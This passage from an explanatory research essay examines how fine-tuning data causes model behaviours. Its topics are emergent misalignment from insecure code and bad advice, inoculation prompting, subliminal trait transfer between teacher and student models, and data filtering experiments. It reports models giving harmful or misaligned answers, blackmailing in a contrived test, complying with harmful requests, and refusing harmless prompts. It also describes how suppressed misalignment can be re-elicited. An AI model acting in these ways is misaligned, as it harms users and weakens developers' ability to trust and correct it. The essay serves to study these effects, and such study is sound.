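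The control does not rule out that the model learned to be harmful only when a prompt resembles its training, because the educational reason is extra text that appears in every training prompt and in none of the original test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset was significantly misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

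Nadaf could not reproduce the difference in the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find the expected difference with a more sensitive measure, which calculates how the first training step would change the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the educational step did. But the difference was only about 7% of what the two steps had in common, and a step on ordinary chat data favoured misaligned answers more than either. So for this model, there is some evidence that intent affects the gradient, but none that it affects the finished model's answers.

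### Inoculation prompting

A single sentence added to the training examples can also change their apparent intent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that began with a system prompt asking for an unwanted trait, then tested the models without that prompt. In a simple case, all the training responses were in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English in the test but still often used capitals.

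For emergent misalignment, the sentence was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Misalignment fell sharply, even though the users' messages and the responses stayed the same. The models still wrote insecure code in the test, so they had learned that narrow habit from the examples with much less of the broad misalignment.

Tan and colleagues tried several alternatives to the added sentence and found that its meaning matters, not just its presence. A prompt stating that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also prevented most of the misalignment. A placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

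They suggest that the added sentence makes the training responses less surprising, so training has less to change. The loss function gives a reason to expect this. When training raises the probability $p$ of a token, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has size $1 - p$. If the model gives the first token of a harmful response a probability of 0.02, the gradient has size 0.98. If the added sentence raises that probability to 0.5, the size falls to 0.5.

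To test the idea, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief responses. Asking for brevity during training removed almost all the brevity from the test responses and kept most of the playfulness. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that they also found prompts work better the more strongly they bring out the trait before training.

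However, inoculation does not remove the trait from the model. Dubiński and colleagues brought misalignment back with the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers from an inoculated model by telling it that it writes *secure* code. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were better at bringing back a behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

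Apparent intent helps explain why a model is misaligned in ordinary conversation and not only in settings that resemble its training. But the educational dataset and inoculation don't show that a model learns nothing harmful when its training prompts give a good reason for the responses.

Apparent intent is also hard to define. Tan and colleagues trained a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It also became misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The "malicious, evil" prompt reduced the misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent even in these answers. That may be true, but if the only sign of malign intent in a dataset is that it causes misalignment, no result could count against the explanation. To test it, someone would have to judge the intent of the examples before training, without knowing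 the result.

### The form of the task

Insecure code differs from bad medical advice in format as well as subject. The code dataset contains coding tasks, while the medical dataset contains answers to people's questions, which is also the format of the tests for emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote datasets to separate the effects of format and content. For example, they turned a question about donating blood into a coding task with the same bad advice in the program. With the content held constant, misalignment was lower in the code format for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

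They also measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more "evil" answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evil" score. For the advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of this correlation. They found no link between closeness and open-endedness for insecure code.

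Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from task by using 12 datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on misaligned responses from one dataset at a time and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to give harmful tutoring about sport than to write harmful critiques. Ordinary collections of bad advice could not have shown this difference, because they contain only one task.

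The pattern also appeared in a small model that Askin and colleagues trained on an artificial language. Each task had two permissible answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". Nothing in the data was harmful or suggested bad intentions, yet the "misaligned" answers spread more readily within a task than across tasks. The structure of the tasks can therefore shape how a habit spreads, whether or not the habit is bad.

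Intent and task are compatible explanations because intent concerns why the model gives harmful answers instead of harmless ones, while task concerns why it gives them to some prompts more than others.

One result does favour an explanation based on what the examples suggest about the assistant. When Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over medicine, finance, sport and code, broad misalignment increased. Neither merging separately trained models nor training on an equally varied harmless mixture could account for the full increase. If broad misalignment were only a by-product of learning each narrow task, spreading the examples out should have weakened it. Bad advice about four subjects, however, is better evidence of a generally bad adviser than the same amount about one. The result fits the view that fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, though it comes from one model.

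### Some bad examples matter more than others

If a shared property were the whole explanation, it would not matter which bad examples a developer removed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* with three sets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one set and asked it 44 questions, from medical emergencies to what it would do as ruler of the world. At least 95% of its answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after training on the career advice.

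They then estimated how much each example influenced the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to the same question. They removed a fifth of the career examples, chosen in various ways, and retrained the model. Each condition had 12 runs, combining four initialisations with three data orders, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the differences.

| Career examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
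|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses, labelled all the examples unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked them by its confidence. Filtering by that ranking hardly helped. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, though, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering by its ranking worked nearly as well as filtering by influence. Harmfulness thus explains much of the difference between good and bad advice, but little of the variation within bad advice.

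The differences between examples were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. They also repeated tiny selections until training was as long as on the full dataset. The top 1%, or 59 examples, then produced most of the full dataset's effect, while the bottom 1% produced almost none.

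Even the low-influence examples can cause misalignment. Training on only the bottom 5% could leave about 20% of answers misaligned, several times the rate before fine-tuning. A random 5% of the data caused slightly more misalignment than the whole set. A few hundred pieces of bad career advice are enough to cause misalignment, and the choice of examples matters little unless someone deliberately picks from one end of the ranking.

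Examples from the two ends of the ranking suggest that the absurdity of the advice might explain an example's influence. One of the most influential examples advises a customer service representative to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one, which could pass for a careless but honest answer.

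Paulo and colleagues had a language model score the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the link was only moderate, and selecting data by these scores changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Training loss and length predicted very little. Some of the difference may come from how well an example teaches bad career advice, because a model trained on the least influential fifth also gave such advice less often (just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95%). Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

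The explanation probably depends on the starting model as well as the text. For the same base model with different random seeds, influence rankings correlated at 0.75–0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3–0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Rankings from other models could still guide the filtering of OLMo's data, but OLMo's own ranking generally worked better. A property that explains the ranking must therefore include something about the starting model, such as what it had already learned about careers.

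### A case that nobody planted

Betley and Paulo trained on data in which every example was bad by design. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B that came from its ordinary training data. The model refused harmful requests, but complied in 7.6% of attempts when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The behaviour appeared during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one.

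Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how well the difference between the two responses matched the change in the model's behaviour, measured in its activations. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining lowered harmful compliance by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead lowered it by 78%, to 1.7%. Harmful compliance was 6.7% after removing random pairs and 5.0% after swapping random pairs, so part of the benefit of swapping did not depend on which pairs were swapped.

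The top examples here had an obvious property in common, since they were harmful requests in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model look only for this kind of difference, by comparing how toxic the two responses were. This did better than the activation method when they removed 3,000 pairs (3.5% compared with 5.1%) and slightly worse when they removed 30,000. The list of top examples therefore added little once someone had read it and identified the property.

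### Causes that reading does not reveal

Both approaches so far assume that a person who reads the right examples could notice what matters. That assumption fails for subliminal learning. In experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers have nothing to do with birds. Askin and colleagues recount that misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the data was filtered.

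The numbers in the training data are a cause of the student's preference, since numbers from a teacher without the trait would not have produced it. But the relevant fact about them is that they came from a teacher with the trait.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and the student had different base models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why this matters. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let one small training step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $\Delta$ give the teacher its trait. For some unrelated text, let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the parameters into a change in the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

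$$\delta = \eta\,\epsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the text is about. The text only affects how far the student moves in that direction, through $J\Delta$. If the student starts from a different model, its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's in this way, and most of the difference in their outputs is unrelated to owls. The argument covers one small step in which the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs. In SFT, it is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, which are a noisier signal.

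The experiments by Askin and colleagues are consistent with this. Their students started from the same model as the teacher. With Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned teachers gave harmful answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' answers to everyday prompts gave harmful answers 58% of the time, although a language model had filtered out the misaligned answers. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' solutions to maths problems did so only 26% of the time, despite having more than six times as many examples.

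In a variant called distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text that may come from another model, so the teacher and the text can be changed separately. Askin and colleagues used one model misaligned in medical tutoring and another misaligned in summaries about sport. When the first was the teacher, the student's average misalignment was 53% after training on the first model's text and 52% after training on the second's. When the second was the teacher, the figures were 13% and 16%, respectively. The student's misalignment depended mainly on the teacher, so examining the text would not have revealed the cause.

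In SFT there are no separate probabilities to inspect, so any trace must be in the tokens. Askin and colleagues cite a study which found that the transfer depends on a small set of tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. A researcher needs the teachers as well as the data to find those tokens. The developer should therefore record who or what wrote her training responses. If an over-cautious version of the same chat model wrote the 100 helpful answers, they could make her model more cautious even though they contain only bread recipes and polite emails.

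### Lists, properties and new data

Ignoring interactions between examples, one can write the effect of example $i$ as

$$e_i = b\,P_i + r_i$$

where $P_i$ is 1 if the example has the proposed property and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the property's average effect, and $r_i$ is whatever is particular to that example. If $b$ is large and the $r_i$ are small, the property is the explanation, and a list of top examples only illustrates it. This was the case in the planted-weights experiment, where the rule behind an agent's choices mattered and the particular choices probably did not.

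If the $r_i$ are large and stay similar when training is repeated, the list contains information that the property leaves out. In Paulo and colleagues' results, both the shared property and the particular examples mattered. Training on the full set of bad career advice raised misalignment from under 5% to about 45%, and the choice of which fifth to remove then moved it between 40% and 55%. Their list is useful for cleaning that dataset for that model, but it would be a poor guide to other models and doesn't apply to examples that nobody has scored. A list is also the better explanation when the examples are unique, for instance if only one training document contains a particular fact.

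A shared property belongs in the explanation if it correctly predicts the effect of new examples. The developer proposes that her model refuses the process question because violent words appeared only with refusals. A more general version is that any word that appears only with refusals will come to trigger them. To test this, she could write a second dataset with 100 harmful requests that contain the word "drug", each paired with a refusal, and 100 ordinary requests without the word. If the general version is right, a model trained on this dataset should refuse to say which drugstores are open on Sunday, but should be no more likely than before to refuse a question about killing a process.

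She should write down that prediction before she trains anything. To test whether the missing harmless uses are responsible, she should train on a second dataset of the same size, with the same number of refusals, in which some of the ordinary requests contain "drug" and get helpful answers. She should also vary the form of the requests, because all her harmful prompts might be questions that begin with "How do I" while the harmless ones are instructions, and the model could have learned that difference instead.

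The developer should choose her test prompts as carefully as her training data and include some that closely resemble her training examples. Otherwise, she may conclude that the matched dataset removed a habit when it only confined it to fewer situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

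If the model trained on the drug data tells users where to find a drugstore, the general version is wrong. The narrower claim about violent words could still be true, and she could test it with violent words that don't appear in the original 200 pairs.

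## What does it show when removing the blamed examples changes nothing?

Sometimes a developer removes the training pairs at the top of an attribution ranking, trains again, and gets a model that refuses the process question as often as before. She can't tell from this result alone whether those pairs contributed to the original refusals. She would see the same result if the remaining pairs were enough to cause the refusals, if the starting model already tended to refuse, if only a small part of each pair mattered, or if the ranking had picked the wrong pairs.

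### Seven habits and four ways to filter them

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tried to rid a chat model of ordinary habits by removing training examples. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, the model trained on 100 billion tokens, with a focus on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of a public SFT dataset for this model.

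They chose seven behaviours that set the fine-tuned model apart from the mid-trained one: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal in politics, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions.

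Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples for each behaviour with four kinds of method. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell responses with the behaviour from those without it. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it had shifted them on the test questions. The fourth was an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read and scored every example. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with removing the same number of random examples.

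For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. The probe for ethical frameworks seemed to work, but that training run had gone badly, and the model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed more and more examples, following the judge's ranking. This reduced the habit, but random removal reduced it just as much.

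The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially odd. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contained the word "feeling". Yet removing 2,500 examples did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. When Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, the share of answers with bold text did not fall either.

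Training on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems, also produced most of the seven behaviours, including the liberal lean and the both-sides habit. The effects on bold text and validation of feelings were weaker in these models, and refusals did not increase.

Refusal was also the main behaviour that filtering did reduce, most effectively with the probe and the judge. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the coding problems, the model refused again, more often than a model trained on the whole dataset without the top 10%. Even without the matching control of adding a random quarter, the evidence that the selected examples caused refusal is fairly strong, because removing them reduced the behaviour and adding them brought it back.

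### A control with known bad data

The methods might simply have been unable to find the right examples. Rosser and Lee therefore tried them on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations, which do not. Each method removed half of the mixture:

| Examples removed | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
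|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Top half by activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Top half by LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all the risky advice, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the misaligned answers. Filtering worked similarly in Paulo and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad advice. But risky advice made up half of this dataset, while explicit validation of feelings made up only 0.2% of the other. The control shows that the judge can find common, obvious examples, which is easier than finding rare ones.

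The fine-tuning was also much shorter than the real one. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, the model trained on 25,000 examples 49% of the time, and OLMo's published fine-tuned model 98% of the time. Rosser and Lee therefore studied an early part of the change from text predictor to assistant. Full training could teach habits that this short run only brought out of the mid-trained model. It would also supply about a hundred times as many examples of each habit, which might make filtering even harder.

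Sampling error also matters when claiming that nothing changed. If a behaviour occurs in 60 of 100 answers before filtering and 50 of 100 afterwards, the drop could easily be due to chance. A test of this size can rule out a very large drop but not a moderate one.

### More causes than the behaviour needs

Suppose a dataset contains 500 similar refusals, and the model needs at least 50 of them, no matter which, to refuse the process question. Removing up to 450 changes nothing, but removing 451 stops the behaviour. An accurate deletion score for each example is therefore zero, even though the behaviour depends on the refusals as a group.

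This is overdetermination, a long-standing problem for accounts of causation based on what would have happened otherwise. In "Causation" (1973), David Lewis proposed, roughly, that one event causes another if the second depends on the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. None of the 500 refusals meets this condition. Lewis set aside cases in which several events have an equal claim to being the cause, because he had no firm opinions about them.

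"Causes and Explanations" (2005), by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, defines causes in a way that covers these cases. An event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain changes to other events. If 450 of the other refusals were missing, the behaviour would depend on each of the remaining 50, so every refusal counts as a cause. (In a later version, Halpern counts each one only as part of a cause.) Hana Chockler and Halpern defined an event's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. Here $k = 450$, so each refusal has a responsibility of 1/451.

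The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, divides the whole effect among the examples. Imagine adding the 500 refusals to the dataset one at a time in random order. The behaviour appears with the fiftieth, and each refusal has the same chance of being in that position, so each receives a share of

$$\phi_i = \Pr(\text{example } i \text{ comes fiftieth}) = \frac{1}{500}$$

Unlike the deletion scores, these shares add up to the full effect. But each refusal would also have a Shapley value of 1/500 if it independently added 1/500 of the effect. Removing 250 refusals would then halve the behaviour, whereas in the first case it would change nothing. A developer who has only the Shapley values cannot tell which result to expect.

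In Rosser and Lee's control, removing examples at random took out half of the risky advice but reduced misalignment by only about a quarter. The risky examples were partly redundant, though the effect had no sharp threshold.

But redundancy within a small class cannot explain their main result. If only the 300 examples with the word "feeling" could teach the model to validate feelings, a good ranking would put them among the 2,500 examples removed. For a redundant class to survive the removal of 6,250 examples chosen by a good ranking, it would have to be very large. It might include any response that sounds like a helpful assistant, which would fit the result that coding problems alone produced most of the habits.

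Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, an informal report from June 2026, has clearer evidence of redundancy. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo dataset. After training on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 when it summarised documents from that year, but it did not after training on the dataset's original responses, which came from other models.

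The researchers then singled out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date:

- Gemini responses to these prompts, with original responses to all the others, produced the doubt.
- When they dropped these prompts and used Gemini responses for all the others, the doubt remained almost unchanged.
- Original responses to these prompts, with Gemini responses to all the others, removed the doubt.

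The first result shows that the Gemini responses about dates were enough to cause the doubt, and the second shows that the remaining Gemini responses were also enough. The Gemini responses about dates were therefore not necessary, so the third result must mean that the original responses prevented the doubt by showing the model another way to handle dates. Google DeepMind found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, where the important prompts were the 540 that led to role-play.

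A developer who finds that deletion does nothing should therefore still try replacement. Adding a few helpful answers to questions about killing processes might stop the unwanted refusals, even if the refusals in her training data are so redundant that deleting most of them has no effect. That would repair the model, but it would not identify the training pairs that caused the problem.

The sharp threshold of 50 is only a convenience. When Google DeepMind replaced original responses with Gemini ones at random, the doubt about dates increased smoothly with the number replaced. Blackmail increased with fewer Gemini responses, even when they replaced only 89 of the 10,000. Those 89 were all responses to prompts from a safety dataset that at least one of the two sources had refused.

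### Taught or elicited

Fine-tuning teaches a behaviour if the model learns it from the training data. It elicits a behaviour if the starting model already shows it in some circumstances and fine-tuning makes those circumstances common. Rosser and Lee suspect most of the seven behaviours they studied were elicited. On this view, mid-training gave OLMo one or more assistant personas with these habits. Fine-tuning on any set of assistant-like responses then strengthens a persona along with its habits, much as harmful fine-tuning seems to strengthen a persona the model already had.

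They tested this on the mid-trained model by starting its reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its own text, and separately by counting only its usable assistant answers. Both changes brought it closer to the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A reasonable gap remained for bold text, refusal and the validation of feelings, and starting with "Okay," did not increase refusals. Counting only usable answers gives weak evidence for single behaviours, because only 4 to 30 of the mid-trained model's roughly 100 answers qualified, depending on the behaviour.

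In another test, Rosser and Lee took responses from OLMo's published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too, except for refusal and the validation of feelings. But it might seldom write such beginnings itself.

According to these tests, refusal and the validation of feelings are both taught behaviours. Filtering reduced refusal, as expected, but did not reduce the validation of feelings. So elicitation cannot explain all the failures, and this one must have another explanation.

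Removing examples from the SFT data may change nothing because the model had already learned the behaviour in mid-training. OLMo's mid-training data included Tulu 3, a collection that its developers reused for the SFT dataset. When Rosser and Lee started from the model before mid-training and trained four times as long, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the validation of feelings at 10%. But filtered models with lower behaviour scores were often worse assistants overall, which could account for part of the improvement.

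Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the habits through faint traces spread over the whole dataset. The coding experiment cannot rule this out, because other models wrote the responses, and their solutions to coding problems might carry traces of their habits. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the starting model and the source of the responses independently. The habits should depend mainly on the starting model if fine-tuning elicited them, and on which model wrote the responses if fine-tuning taught them through faint traces.

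In Google DeepMind's experiments, blackmail and doubt about dates changed with the model that wrote the responses, even though the prompts and the starting model stayed the same. Expressions of negative emotion after repeated criticism hardly depended on which model wrote the responses, but declined when the prompts changed. Two behaviours of the same model can therefore need different explanations.

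### Causes that interact

A behaviour may need both a persona from earlier training and fine-tuning that brings it out. Richard Lewontin argued in "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" (1974) that when causes act together like this, there is often no answer to how much of the result is due to each. If two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

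Suppose researchers measure refusals of harmless prompts in four invented models:

| | No refusal persona from earlier training | Refusal persona from earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 200 pairs | 2% | 5% |
| With the 200 pairs | 5% | 60% |

The two causes together raise the rate by 58 percentage points. If we add the persona first and the pairs second, the persona contributes 3 points and the pairs 55, so the pairs get 95% of the credit. In the reverse order, the pairs get 5%. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives each cause 29 points. This even split comes from the averaging rule and doesn't mean that the pairs alone produced half of the increase in refusals.

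If the rates had been 2%, 5%, 5% and 8%, each cause would have added 3 points in either order, and the shares would have made sense. The original effects don't add up in log-odds either. If they did, the model with both causes would refuse about 12% of the time, not 60%.

Comparing many models doesn't produce a general share either, because the share depends on which models are compared. If every model in a group has the persona and half were trained on the pairs, the pairs account for all the systematic variation in refusals. If every model was trained on the pairs and half have the persona, the persona accounts for all of it, even though the table is the same for both groups.

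Both causes still contribute, and we can still explain the difference in a specific comparison. If a developer's starting model already has the persona, the 200 pairs explain why refusals rose from 5% to 60%. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and SFT, and Lewontin's argument is a reason not to split that credit between the two.

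*TuCo* proposes a number that looks like such a division, for one response at a time. It treats the pretrained layers' outputs as a pretraining component and the differences that fine-tuning makes to them as a fine-tuning component. Adding up each component over the layers at the last token gives $P$ and $F$, and the tuning contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert F \rVert}{\lVert P \rVert + \lVert F \rVert}$$

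where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The measure responds to differences one would expect to matter. In eight of nine models, it separated chat prompts from ordinary web text well. Three kinds of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, lowered it. In four of six models, it was also clearly lower for prompts that got past the model's refusals than for those that did not.

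But the calculation feeds the pretrained layers activations that fine-tuning has already changed, so the pretraining component does not describe how the pretrained model would have responded. Suppose a model's state is a single number that starts at 1. Fine-tuning has changed only the first layer, which now adds 1 instead of 0. The second layer adds 10 if the state is at least 2. The pretrained model ends at 1 and the fine-tuned model at 12. The pretraining component is $P = 0 + 10$ and the fine-tuning component is $F = 1 + 0$, so the tuning contribution is 1/11, or 9%, even though the second layer would have added nothing without fine-tuning.

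If the same calculation uses the pretrained model's states, $P = 0$ and $F = 1$, so the contribution is 100%. The measure has a definite value because its definition fixes which states to use, just as fixing the order gave definite shares in the table. Lewontin's argument therefore still applies to it. The measure could also be misleadingly low for an elicited behaviour, in which a small change from fine-tuning triggers a large mechanism from pretraining.

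The measure also doesn't show which training data caused the response. *TuCo* reports that strengthening the fine-tuning component by 25% raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, and concludes that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. The scaling is a real intervention on the model, but it doesn't support the conclusion about the data. OLMo began to lean liberal after training on coding problems, so a fine-tuned model's opinions don't have to come from opinions in its fine-tuning data.

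### Documents, sentences and tokens

Sometimes only part of a training example causes a behaviour, and an attribution method that gives the whole example a single score may miss that part. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) had little success reducing toxicity in a small model by removing whole documents, but a method that worked on single tokens reduced it several-fold.

However, the second method differed from the first in more than its unit. It subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that common words no longer scored highly. It gave priority to tokens in documents with many high scores. Besides removing the selected tokens, it penalised the model during training for giving them a high probability.

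In another experiment by Coalson and colleagues, leaving the selected tokens out of the loss more than halved toxicity, but actively training against them with the penalty reduced it much further. They had a 410-million-parameter model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The share was 57.5% after ordinary training, 26% when the tokens were left out of the loss, and about 9% with the penalty.

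In the small model for which the influence ranking failed, filtering documents with a toxicity classifier lowered toxicity by 39% or 46%, depending on the measure, whereas removing the most influential half of the data had lowered it by only 33%. The comparison favours the classifier, because Coalson and colleagues also used it to measure toxicity and replaced the filtered documents with clean text. Still, the document was not always too large a unit, and the original failure was at least partly due to the ranking.

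Penalising only the highest-scoring tokens did not work well either. In the 410-million-parameter model, it left 43% of prompts with a toxic continuation. Including one neighbour on each side of each flagged token reduced this to 9%, but including two raised it to 45%. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the wider selection took in too much harmless text. They had to find out by trial that a flagged token with one neighbour on each side worked better than the whole document or the token alone.

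These experiments used web text, not prompt-response pairs, but the idea applies to SFT. An answer about a bad day at work might be mostly practical advice, with one sentence validating the user's feelings. A researcher could keep the answer and exclude that sentence from the loss. Unlike deleting the example, this would leave the rest of the dataset unchanged.

Rosser and Lee's experiment with bold text was already close to such a test, since it removed the asterisks and kept the words. Bold text persisted anyway, so the choice of unit probably does not explain why. One possibility is that headings, lists and other formatting in the training responses favoured bold text even after the asterisks were gone.

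### Rankings that miss the cause

A method can also estimate influence so badly that it removes the wrong examples. In the control with financial advice, EK-FAC was only slightly better than random removal. It removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did (4,249 examples versus 4,058) but left about twice as much misalignment. Either it mattered which examples remained, or much of the difference came from chance in training. Either way, counting the bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining.

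Other gradient methods may do better. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers a model gives after training on them. In the best case, scoring examples by this alignment ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one from a closely matched set 86.5% of the time. The score can therefore be used to distinguish insecure examples from secure ones, but this result doesn't show what effect removing the insecure examples would have.

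The LLM judge did best in the control, but its instructions may have suited the seven behaviours less well. Rosser and Lee gave it a description of the behaviour and told it to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference, hedging and reluctance to disagree. An answer that openly validates a user's feelings might score high, but so might thousands of answers that are merely polite. A search for the word "feeling" could well have filtered for this kind of validation better than the judge did.

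A poor ranking cannot explain everything, because the coding-only experiment involved no ranking. That model leaned liberal and presented both sides after training on data that contained little politics or ethics, so those habits would have been hard to remove even with a perfect ranking of the full dataset. The habit of validating feelings was weaker after coding-only training, so a poor ranking is a more plausible explanation for why removing examples didn't change it.

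Matlin and colleagues recommend checking the estimator before giving up an explanation. A researcher can compare its scores with the results of retraining a model small enough to retrain many times. If the scores don't match those results either, the failed removal gives little evidence about whether the proposed property of the data matters.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each explanation for a failed removal predicts a different result when the researcher changes something other than the number of examples removed:

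| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant examples | Remove the whole class, then put back small random parts of it | The behaviour disappears without the class, and any sufficiently large part restores it |
| Behaviour already in the starting model | Train different starting models on data without the class, using responses from several sources | The behaviour appears without the class and depends on the starting model more than on who wrote the responses |
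| Wrong unit | Keep the examples but exclude the suspected words from the loss, with equally many random words as a control | The behaviour declines only when the suspected words are excluded |
| Poor ranking | Remove the same number of examples by a known label or a word search | The behaviour declines, although removal by the ranking did nothing |

The first experiment requires identifying the class without relying on the ranking. Otherwise, a researcher might think she had removed every relevant example when the ranking had missed half of them. She should also replace the removed examples with unrelated ones, so that the model does not become a worse assistant simply because it has fewer training examples.

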